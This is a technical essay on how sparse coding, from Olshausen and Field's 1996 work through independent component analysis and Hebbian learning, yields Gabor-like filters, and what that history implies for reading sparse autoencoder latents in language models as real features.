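# What visual neuroscience learned about whether sparse codes reveal a system's real features

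## Receptive fields, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding describes each item of data, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock. It entered neuroscience as a theory of how the brain represents images. In 1996 Olshausen and Field reported, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, that an algorithm searching for sparse descriptions of photographs found patterns much like those that drive cells in the visual cortex. Since 2022, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have applied the same kind of algorithm, the sparse autoencoder, to the internal activity of language models. They often interpret its output as a list of the features a model uses. Vision scientists had already encountered a problem with this kind of interpretation, which is that an algorithm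 can produce convincing patterns for reasons that have little to do with the system under study.

### Cells in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive visual input. A V1 neuron fires electrical impulses at a rate that depends on a small part of the scene. Its receptive field is the pattern of stimulation it responds to, such as a patch of light and dark.

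Hubel and Wiesel (1959) mapped receptive fields in V1, also called striate cortex, by hand in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They recorded from single cells in anaesthetized cats while shining a spot of light, typically about one degree across, on one place after another. They marked a place as excitatory if the spot raised the cell's firing rate and inhibitory if it lowered the rate. Studying one cell thoroughly took two to nine hours. Receptive fields in the retina are round, with a centre and a surrounding ring of opposite sign. Many of the cortical fields had a long, narrow central strip with flanks of opposite sign, which explains why the cells preferred edges and bars at a particular angle. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light lay along its excitatory strip. The same slit had no effect when turned horizontal, because it then covered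 little of the strip and much of the flanks.

Neurons of this kind, with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, are V1's simple cells. To a fair approximation a simple cell is a linear filter: it multiplies the light at each point by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. A picture of the weights is then a good summary of the cell, and there are faster ways to get one than moving a spot around. An experimenter can show the cell a long series of random-noise images $n_1, \dots, n_K$, record the firing rate $s_k$ that each one evokes, and take the weighted average

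$$F=\frac{s_1 n_1+\dots+s_K n_K}{s_1+\dots+s_K}.$$

Spike-triggered averaging, also called reverse correlation, maps a cell's receptive field by averaging noise images, weighted by the cell's response to each. Pixels that excite the cell come out bright, and pixels that do not affect it average out to grey. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* applies the method to simulated cells, using 70,000 noise images of 16 by 16 pixels each. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* states that the estimate is unbiased only if the stimuli have no preferred direction, as with Gaussian white noise. With photographs, correlations between neighbouring pixels would distort the map, and a property of the images would be mistaken for a property of the cell.

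Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, used a variant with striped gratings as stimuli to map simple cells in macaque monkeys, and fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to each map. A Gabor function is a sinusoidal grating faded out by a Gaussian window:

$$h(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

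$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The second line shifts and rotates the coordinates so that $(x_0,y_0)$ is the centre of the field and $\theta$ is its orientation. $A$ is the amplitude. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how far the Gaussian window extends across and along the stripes, respectively. The spatial frequency of the grating, $f$, is in cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase $\varphi$ sets the position of the stripes within the window. At $\varphi=0$, a bright stripe lies in the middle and the field is symmetric. At $\varphi=\pi/2$, a bright half and a dark half meet at the centre, as at an edge.

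The Gabor function described the measured shapes well across the 70 cells that Ringach kept for analysis. But it can produce a single blob if its window is narrow or a row of stripes if the window is wide, so two sets of filters can both be "Gabor-like" and still look different.

### Describing things with few elements

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) places sparse codes between local and dense codes. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, which makes the code easy to read but limits $N$ neurons to $N$ items. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active for any item, which allows up to $2^N$ items but makes the code hard to decode. A sparse code represents each item with a different small set of active neurons. With 100 neurons and exactly three active at a time, there are 161,700 combinations. Sparse codes also save energy, because every impulse uses some, and this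 is part of their appeal as a theory of the brain.

The version that matters for learned features rebuilds the input from a dictionary, a learned set of patterns or directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$:

$$x\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,d_i,\qquad\text{with only a few } a_i\neq 0.$$

The dictionary stays the same for all inputs and the coefficients $a_i$ change from one input to the next.

A two-by-two image can be written as four brightness values, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. Suppose the dictionary contains six bars: two rows, two columns and two diagonals. The image (3, 5, 0, 2) is then three times the top row (1, 1, 0, 0) plus two times the right column (0, 1, 0, 1), so only two of the six coefficients are nonzero. A dictionary of single pixels would need three. The bar dictionary is overcomplete because it has six elements for four dimensions, so the same image can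 be described in more than one way. The evenly lit image (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, is the sum of the two rows, of the two columns, or of the two diagonals. All three descriptions are exact and equally sparse, so which one is found depends on the procedure, not the image.

In practice the algorithm has to find the dictionary as well. Olshausen and Field did this by minimizing a cost with two parts, which in simplified notation is

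$$E=\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages many elements from being active together. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. One choice for $S$ is the absolute value, which makes the second part an L1 penalty. A single coefficient of 2 then gives a penalty of 2, while two coefficients of $\sqrt2$, with the same total squared activity, give about 2.83. For each image, the algorithm first solves for the coefficients and then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error.

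### Superposition in neural networks

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. These vectors are hard to interpret because each entry, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

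A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Under this hypothesis, the network stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions that are rarely active together, so some neurons must take part in several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

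In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90% absence, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. It registers as a negative number on the two far corners, but the network's ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The remaining interference does little harm as long as the features are seldom active together. Large networks have room for many more features,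 because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

It is therefore well established that superposition can happen. It is less clear how far it describes large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy networks, the features were known because the experimenters had put them into the data. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively favour a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. An interpreter who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour needs a stricter concept, the *model feature*, which is a variable that the network itself represents and uses, regardless of what an analysis method reports.

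### The sparse autoencoder

The AI company Conjecture argued in its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that sparse coding is the natural tool for decomposing activation vectors if they are sparse sums of many directions. Superposition involves more directions than dimensions, and many familiar methods, such as principal component analysis, cannot return that many.

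A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active hidden units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It compares the activation vector $x$ with a large number of templates, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and passes on only the matches that come out positive. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets. The second formula is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ in proportion to the entries of $z$. Those columns are the dictionary. A latent is one hidden unit together with the direction it writes, and the word does not imply that the studied network uses that direction for anything.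 Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, much as in the 1996 cost. The main departure is in how the coefficients come about. Olshausen and Field's algorithm solves for them afresh with every image, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass, which keeps the method affordable at scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4 from 40 billion tokens.

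The L1 penalty makes the SAE always underestimate how strongly a latent is active. Suppose a single latent is active, its direction has length one, its correct strength is $c$, and the SAE's estimate is $z$. The loss is $(c-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=c-\lambda/2$. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, an encoder that keeps only the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$.

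Once an SAE is trained, researchers look at the text on which a latent is most active and give the latent a description, such as "legal terminology". It is doubtful to conclude from this that the model has a feature for legal terminology, even if the SAE reconstructs the model's activations well. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active per input could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, and its dictionary would have no structure.

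### Where a dictionary gets its form

A learned dictionary can depend on the data, the penalty and fitting procedure, the studied system's architecture, and the system's trained weights, but only the weights show what the system learned.

The data influence which features sparse coding finds. When Olshausen and Field gave their algorithm artificial images composed of isolated pixels, it learned isolated pixels, and when they gave it images composed of gratings, it learned gratings. Some of the structure of a language model's input text likewise reaches its activations, whatever the network does with it. If a layer only assigned each word an arbitrary vector, an SAE could still find latents that fire on particular words, and a reader could easily label them.

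Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained several kinds of SAE on them. When all directions were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which picks the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs rather than within each input, came close to only 3 of the 3,200, though it still accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data. The data and dictionary size were the same, so the difference comes from the sparsity rule and its effect on training.

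Architecture can favour some directions before any training. In many layers, the network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. No comparable operation singles out axes in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that the model's layers read from and add to. Architecture can also make an image network's filters localized, whatever the network has learned, if each unit receives input from only a small window of the picture.

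These influences are hard to separate by looking at the result, because a language model is trained on the same sort of text that the researcher later feeds it. A latent for legal terminology might reflect a distinction that the model uses, or only the fact that legal texts repeat certain words, and its top examples could look alike in both cases. SAEs do have one advantage over the 1996 algorithm, because they take their input from the system they are meant to explain. Olshausen and Field's dictionary was learned from photographs, without any brain recordings, so its resemblance to V1 was the only evidence connecting it to the brain.

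Researchers can tell the sources apart with a randomized baseline, in which they repeat the analysis after replacing the learned part of the system or method with random values. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper includes a small one. They measured the kurtosis of their coefficients, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few are very large. It was 20 with the learned dictionary but already 7.0 with a random one, because the penalty pushes activity into few coefficients whatever the dictionary. The rise from 7.0 to 20 was therefore the sign that the algorithm had learned something, since the coefficients would have been sparse without learning.

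Researchers can build a random baseline for SAEs by randomizing either the studied network or part of the SAE. In the first case, they randomize the network's weights and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, which keeps the texts, architecture and fitting procedure but removes what the network learned. In the second, they leave the network unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues freeze either the decoder at random values, so that the dictionary consists of random directions, or the encoder, so that it is largely random which inputs activate which latent. If an SAE on the trained network scores no better on a test than an SAE on the randomized network, the score is no evidence of learned features, though the trained network may still have them and a different test might find them. If an SAE with a frozen decoder scores as well as a fully trained one, the score does not depend on having fitted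 the directions, but this leaves open how much the network's own training contributed.

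## How sparse coding turned photographs into Gabor-like filters

By the mid-1990s several groups had trained learning algorithms on photographs, hoping to get filters like those of simple cells. A simple cell's receptive field is localized, oriented and bandpass. Bandpass means that the cell responds only to a limited range of spatial frequencies, and not to broad gradients or very fine grain. According to Olshausen and Field, no earlier attempt had produced filters with all three properties in a set complete enough to rebuild any image. Their algorithm produced such a set, even though its objective has no term for edges, orientation or position.

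### From independence to sparsity

Olshausen and Field's original goal was a code whose coefficients are as statistically independent as possible, rather than a sparse one, because they thought such a code brings out the structure in a signal. To pursue independence, they used entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is. The entropies of the individual coefficients add up to at least the entropy of the whole set, and the two are equal only if the coefficients are independent. If the code keeps all the information in the image, the entropy of the whole set is fixed, so lowering the individual entropies brings the coefficients closer to independence.

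A coefficient can have low entropy in many ways, such as by staying close to one of two values. Olshausen and Field chose sparse distributions, with a single peak at zero and heavy tails, because they conjectured that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any natural image.

The full cost function $E$ differs from the simplified one given earlier only in that the penalty on each coefficient is $S(a_i/\sigma)$, where the constant $\sigma$ sets the size at which a coefficient counts as large. For $S$ they tried the absolute value, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, with qualitatively similar results. All three penalties are higher when activity is spread over several coefficients than when one coefficient carries it. For the logarithm, two coefficients $a$ and $b$ are enough to see why:

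$$\log(1+a^2)+\log(1+b^2)=\log\big(1+a^2+b^2+a^2b^2\big).$$

If the length of the vector $(a,b)$ is fixed, $a^2+b^2$ is fixed, and only $a^2b^2$ can change. That product is zero when one coefficient is zero and largest when the two are equal. With length 2, the penalty is $\log 5\approx1.61$ for $(2,0)$ and $\log 9\approx2.20$ for $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$. A plain squared penalty, included in the table for contrast, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor a sparse description.

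| Penalty | Value at (2, 0) | Value at (√2, √2) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| log(1 + x²) | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| −exp(−x²) | −1.02 | −0.27 |
| x² (for contrast) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Olshausen and Field also interpreted the penalty probabilistically in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). Suppose each image is a sum of dictionary elements plus Gaussian noise, and each coefficient independently follows a distribution proportional to $e^{-\lambda S}$, with $\lambda$ in suitable units. The coefficients that minimize $E$ are then the most probable ones given the image. The logarithm corresponds to a Cauchy distribution and the absolute value to a two-sided exponential, while $-e^{-x^2}$ matches no distribution in common use. Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about how the coefficients are distributed. In *Learning Linear,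 Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996), Olshausen used this interpretation to connect the algorithm formally with one that Bell and Sejnowski had published the year before.

### One image at a time

While the algorithm searches for an image's coefficients, it holds the dictionary still. The coefficients follow the downhill direction of $E$, which up to a constant factor is

$$\dot a_i=b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),\qquad b_i=d_i\cdot x,\quad C_{ij}=d_i\cdot d_j.$$

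Here $b_i$ measures how well element $i$ matches the image. The sum subtracts what the active elements already account for, in proportion to how much each overlaps with element $i$. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

If an image is identical to element 1, and elements 1 and 2 both have length one and overlap by 0.8, an ordinary linear filter shaped like element 2 would respond to the image with 0.8. In sparse coding, the coefficient of element 1 rises to nearly 1, which cancels almost all of that 0.8, and an absolute-value penalty removes the rest. The coefficient of element 2 is then exactly zero, even though element 2 matches the image well.

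The logarithmic penalty pulls small coefficients towards zero more strongly, relative to their size, than large ones. In units where $\sigma=1$, the slope of the penalty is $2x/(1+x^2)$. A coefficient of 0.5 has a slope of 0.8, which is 1.6 times its own size, and a coefficient of 3 has a slope of 0.6, only a fifth of its size. The penalty therefore shrinks small coefficients but leaves large ones almost unchanged. The small ones don't generally reach zero, because the slope vanishes there, so "few active elements" in the 1996 results means that few coefficients are far from zero.

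Once it has the coefficients, the algorithm changes the dictionary by a small step:

$$\Delta d_i=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(x-\hat x)\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over many images, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the reconstruction tends to be too dark at some pixel when element $i$ is active, element $i$ becomes brighter at that pixel. Over many rounds, the dictionary moves towards patterns that can rebuild the images even though the penalty suppresses most of the coefficients.

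Doubling every element and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the algorithm could keep reducing the cost function this way without finding any structure in the images. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually adjusting the length of each element so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

They also pointed out that a network could carry out both steps using only local signals. Each unit would receive feedforward input from the image, inhibition from overlapping units, and self-inhibition that grows with its activity. The scheme is therefore a conceivable description of cortex, as are many others.

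### Ten photographs

The training data came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before cutting them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Olshausen and Field multiplied each spatial frequency $f$ in the pictures by

$$R(f)=f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4},\qquad f_0=200\ \text{cycles per picture}.$$

The factor $f$ whitens the images, meaning it removes correlations between pairs of pixels and evens out the variance across frequencies. Low frequencies contain most of the variance in photographs, so without whitening the squared error would mostly reflect errors at those frequencies. The exponential factor removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts. It is close to 1 at 100 cycles, 0.37 at 200 and about 0.07 at 256, the highest frequency the grid can represent along a row. Olshausen published the code with both the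 whitened and the raw images in *Sparse coding simulation software*, so anyone can repeat the experiment with or without whitening.

Olshausen and Field used a dictionary of 192 elements, which they called basis functions, and started each one as a random pattern. They used the logarithmic penalty, with $\lambda/\sigma=0.14$. For each patch, the search for coefficients stopped once the cost was changing by less than 1%, and they updated the dictionary after every 100 patches. The dictionary settled after roughly 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

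The 1996 dictionary could be overcomplete with only 192 elements, even though a patch has 256 pixels, because the filtering leaves far fewer than 256 dimensions of real variation. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, put the number at about 100 for patches of this size after similar filtering. By that count, the dictionary was overcomplete by a factor of nearly two.

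Nearly all of the random patterns turned into small, oriented sets of light and dark stripes. A few became low-frequency patterns that spread over the whole image patch. Together the patterns covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

A dictionary element is the pattern a unit contributes to the reconstruction. It can differ from the pattern the unit responds to, because the search for coefficients is nonlinear. So Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's receptive field, much as Hubel and Wiesel had done with cells, by presenting a single bright pixel at each position, filtered in the same way as the photographs. The receptive fields closely resembled the dictionary elements but were somewhat smaller, as one would expect if competition with other units makes each unit more selective.

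Olshausen and Field compared their filters with simple cells using two averages. The filters had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 in the cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the typical filter passed frequencies over a 2.1-fold range and the typical cell over a 2.8-fold range. The filters were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the cells' receptive fields were about twice as long as wide. Both measures had a standard deviation of 0.5 across the filters. Olshausen and Field called the figures "reasonably similar", which is fair for bandwidth but rather generous for shape, because the filters were noticeably stubbier than the receptive fields. Two averages are also weak evidence of a match, since two populations can agree on both and still contain quite different filters.

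### What the controls rule out

Such a result would mean less if any decomposition of photographs gave oriented filters, and principal component analysis is the obvious test. It finds perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible and whose coefficients are uncorrelated. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8-by-8 patches. The components were not localized, and the great majority did not resemble any known receptive field in cortex. A few of the leading ones were oriented, but only because they mixed a small number of low frequencies. Photographs with randomized phases gave components that looked the same.

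The phase result explains why the method fails. Any image is a sum of gratings, and the phase of each grating determines where its stripes lie. At a sharp edge, gratings of different frequencies line up. Scrambling their phases turns the edge into cloudy noise, even though each frequency is as strong as before. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend only on these strengths, so a method that uses only these correlations cannot distinguish a photograph of a forest from noise with the same spectrum.

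In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field used a picture of squiggly lines to show that lines and edges only appear in the statistics of three or more pixels at once. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new picture with the same statistics, but it had no lines. When they used the joint statistics of 3-by-3 blocks instead, the new picture had the short oriented strokes of the original. A sparsity penalty is sensitive to statistics of three or more pixels because the shape of a coefficient's distribution depends on more than its variance.

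The comparison with principal components thus rules out pairwise statistics as the source of the filters. It does not show whether sparsity in particular is needed, because other methods also use higher-order statistics. Olshausen and Field also did not report running their algorithm on the phase-randomized pictures, which would have been the closest counterpart to the randomized baselines that researchers now use for sparse autoencoders.

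Tests on artificial images show that the learned elements depend on the data, and that the algorithm does not produce Gabor functions from every input. Given images built from isolated pixels or from gratings, with coefficients drawn independently from a sparse distribution, it recovered the pixels or the gratings. Olshausen and Field built a third set of images from overlapping Gabor functions, and the algorithm recovered those too. Principal component analysis could not have done so, because its patterns must be perpendicular. In all three cases the dictionary started from random values.

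However, each artificial image in these tests was a weighted sum of independent, rarely active elements, as the algorithm assumes. The tests show that the algorithm finds such elements where they exist, but not what it returns for images made differently, such as photographs. In a photograph, objects cover one another and light falls on many of them at once, so the image is not a sum of independent patches.

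The comparison with a random dictionary tests the coefficients, not the filters. Learning raised the coefficients' kurtosis from 7.0 to 20 and lowered their entropy from 4.6 to 4.0 bits per coefficient. Olshausen and Field used the same $\lambda/\sigma$ before and after learning, so the learned dictionary accounts for both changes.

A search for coefficients makes even arbitrary elements look sparse. With perpendicular elements and an absolute-value penalty, the best coefficients are the plain matches moved towards zero by a fixed amount, and any match smaller in size than that amount becomes zero. For example, if the matches are 0.3, −0.2, 1.5 and 0.1 and the amount is 0.4, the coefficients are 0, 0, 1.1 and 0, so only one of the four elements is active even though none was fitted to data.

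The 1996 experiments do not show whether the filters depend on the sparsity penalty, because all three penalties favoured sparse coefficients. In *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, Olshausen and Millman varied the assumed distribution of each coefficient, which they described as a mixture of two or three Gaussians, and trained the model on whitened 8-by-8 patches. When they imposed a distribution with two separate peaks, which is not sparse, the dictionary elements did not become localized, oriented and bandpass. They report this result in one sentence, without a picture, but it is the most direct evidence in this group of papers that the filters depend on the penalty as well as on the photographs.

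Olshausen and Millman also let the data determine the distribution. In one version it started flatter than a Gaussian, with three equally wide curves side by side. During training the curves moved to the centre and the distribution became sparse, even though no term in the objective rewarded sparsity. This is a good answer to the objection that the 1996 algorithm found sparsity only because its objective rewarded it. Sparse distributions describe photographs better than the alternatives, at least within this family of models.

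### Larger dictionaries

Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that when the elements of an overcomplete dictionary overlap, the sparsity penalty leaves active only those needed to describe the image. A unit's response therefore depends on which other units could describe the image better, as in the example of the two elements that overlap by 0.8, so it cannot be a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. Real simple cells also depart slightly from linearity, and Olshausen and Field suggest that competition between units may explain this. They also predict how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes, and they propose experiments to test these predictions. The predictions are valuable because they go beyond the shape of the filters, which the model had already reproduced.

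The early dictionaries were only about twofold overcomplete. Olshausen and colleagues later trained much larger ones, using an absolute-value penalty and about a million patches from 50 photographs. They began with 100 elements, one for each dimension left after filtering. These elements were Gabor-like, with bandwidths clustered around 1.5 octaves, which is closer to the bandwidth of cortical cells than the 1.1 octaves reported in 1996. The algorithm was essentially the same, so much of the numerical agreement with cortex depends on the details of the set-up.

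Olshausen and colleagues then made the dictionary 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete and, at each size, adjusted the penalty so that an average of 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients were active. As either size or sparsity increased, the filters stopped forming a single Gabor-like cluster. The largest and sparsest dictionary had about a thousand elements, of which about ten were active for a given patch. It contained long thin ridges, round unoriented blobs, and extended gratings. They think it plausible that the ridges describe contours and the blobs describe corners and line endings.

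Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that as the dictionary approaches ten times overcompleteness, its more diverse elements give a lower absolute-value penalty at the same reconstruction quality. By the algorithm's own standard, the more varied dictionary is therefore better. The familiar Gabor-like filters result from using a small dictionary, so they depend on dictionary size as well as on the photographs. The 1996 dictionary alone is therefore not enough to conclude that natural images consist of Gabor functions.

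Another change to the objective had the opposite effect. Olshausen and colleagues trained paired elements on nature films, penalizing activity that changed quickly as well as activity that was not sparse. These dictionaries stayed Gabor-like even when they were four times overcomplete, with no blobs or ridges.

### What the resemblance supports

Olshausen and Field concluded in 1996 that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple-cell receptive fields". The controls support this as a claim about the model, in which those objectives lead to localized, oriented, bandpass filters given whitened photographs, a linear code and a modest dictionary. The claim covers only spatial properties. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that the model did not yet account for cells that prefer one direction of motion,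 or for the strongly nonlinear responses of cells further along the visual pathway.

Showing that sparse coding is sufficient to produce these filters does not show that the brain uses a sparse code. The algorithm was trained without recordings from neurons, so its training could not have led it to the brain's method if that method were different. Olshausen and Field remarked that the filters should come as no surprise, since natural images contain localized, oriented structure. The same reasoning applies to the cortex, because any system that adapts to that structure might arrive at similar filters, whatever purpose they serve.

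The resemblance is stronger evidence for the theory the less likely it would be if the theory were false. Suppose a brain built for sparse coding would have Gabor-like receptive fields with probability 0.9. Finding them multiplies the odds in favour of sparse coding by nine if a brain built for some other purpose would have them with probability 0.1, but by only about 1.1 if that probability is 0.8. The 1996 experiments in effect measure the probability under sparse coding, and the only alternative they test is principal component analysis.

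In their companion paper, Olshausen and Field called the result a compelling functional explanation of simple cells in terms of sparse coding. On the same page, they conjectured that other objectives of efficient coding, such as full statistical independence, may well produce similar filters. They expected the activity to be sparse in that case too, so they did not see the conjecture as a threat to their explanation. But if objectives that have little to do with sparsity also produce similar filters, the filters' shape is much weaker evidence for sparse coding.

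## Why many different objectives produce the same filters

Bell and Sejnowski (1997) soon provided evidence for Olshausen and Field's conjecture. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, they trained a network to make its outputs statistically independent, with no penalty on activity, and it also learned localized, oriented filters. Researchers have since obtained similar filters from clustering, from models of how synapses change, and from adding noise to images. Although their objectives differ, nearly all of these methods favour filters whose outputs have heavy tails, and in whitened photographs those filters are small, oriented edge detectors.

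### Independence instead of sparsity

Bell and Sejnowski used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each image patch as a sum of patterns whose strengths vary independently, and looks for filters that recover those strengths. They cut 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenery, whitened the patches, and trained 144 filters, as many as there are pixels in a patch. A sigmoid (an S-shaped function) squeezed each filter's output into the range from 0 to 1, and training maximized the joint entropy of the squeezed outputs. Joint entropy is lower when outputs share information, so maximizing it pushes them towards independence.

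Removing correlations alone does not determine the filters, because any rotation of a set of uncorrelated outputs with equal variance is also uncorrelated. Principal components, which fill the whole patch, are one solution. A set of tiny spots, each with a one-pixel center and a surround of opposite sign, is at the other extreme. The independent components fell between the two. Most were localized and oriented, some looked like small checkerboards, and one measured overall brightness.

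The outputs of the independent components also had the heaviest tails. Their kurtosis averaged 13.0, compared with 7.5 for the spots, 6.7 for the principal components and 3 for a Gaussian. Bell and Sejnowski attribute this to their use of a sigmoid, which amounts to assuming that the independent components have heavy tails. This form of ICA therefore rewards much the same thing as sparse coding, although its objective is independence.

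Olshausen and Field's filters covered a broader range of spatial frequencies than Bell and Sejnowski's. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, it produced localized Gabor patches at several scales, much like his. So part of the difference came from how each group had prepared its images.

### One update rule for three kinds of model

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explained the agreement by reducing sparse coding, ICA and models of synaptic plasticity to a single learning rule. In Hebbian learning, the strength of a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Take one neuron that receives an image patch $x$ through weights $w$. Its firing rate is $y=g(w\cdot x)$, where $g$ describes how the neuron turns input into firing. The weights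 change in proportion to $x\,h(y)$, where $h$ describes how plasticity depends on firing. Together these give

$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w\cdot x),\qquad f(u)=h(g(u)).$$

To see what this rule does, let $F$ be the integral of $f$:

$$F(u)=\int_0^u f(v)\,dv,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big\langle F(w\cdot x)\big\rangle=\big\langle x\,f(w\cdot x)\big\rangle .$$

The right-hand side of the second formula is the average weight change, so the rule increases the average of $F$ over the images. Rescaling $w$ to length one after every step stops the weights from growing without limit. The rule therefore searches for the direction in which the average of $F$ is highest, which statisticians call projection pursuit.

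In plasticity models, $g$ describes the neuron and $h$ describes its synapses. Brito and Gerstner used a model of a cortical neuron that stays silent up to an input current of 0.08 nanoamperes, then fires faster by 143 impulses per second per nanoampere. They combined it with a plasticity rule, $h(y)=y^2-by$, that earlier researchers had fitted to data from visual cortex. Synapses weaken when the neuron fires at less than $b=22.1$ impulses per second and strengthen when it fires faster, so the switch comes at $0.08+22.1/143\approx0.23$ nanoamperes. As the input current increases, the combined function $f$ is zero at first, then dips below zero, then rises steeply. *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons* reports a similar outcome for a simulated neuron that fires individual impulses, which developed an oriented filter like those from ICA when trained on natural scenes.

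Sparse coding takes the same form when there is only one unit. With a single dictionary element $w$ of length one and a coefficient $y$ that cannot be negative, the cost is

$$E=\tfrac12\|x-yw\|^2+\lambda S(y).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives $y+\lambda S'(y)=w\cdot x$. The best coefficient is therefore a function of the match alone, $y=g(w\cdot x)$. For the absolute-value penalty, $g(u)=\max(u-\lambda,0)$. The dictionary step is then

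$$\Delta w\propto(x-yw)\,y=x\,g(w\cdot x)-w\,y^2.$$

The last term only changes the length of $w$, which the algorithm holds fixed. The rest is the Hebbian rule with $f=g$, so the nonlinearity comes entirely from the penalty.

With the absolute-value penalty, it is easy to check this by putting the best coefficient back into the cost:

$$E=\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\tfrac12\max(w\cdot x-\lambda,\,0)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $w$, and the second is $-F$. So the best direction for a single sparse-coding unit is one where the match is far above $\lambda$ for some patches, even if most patches don't match at all.

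In ICA, the neuron is linear and the nonlinearity is in the learning rule. A version that maximizes kurtosis has $F(u)=u^4/4$, so $f(u)=u^3$. Bell and Sejnowski's rule contains the term $x\,(1-2s(u))$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, so $f$ falls as the match improves. A second term keeps the filters from shrinking to zero or duplicating one another.

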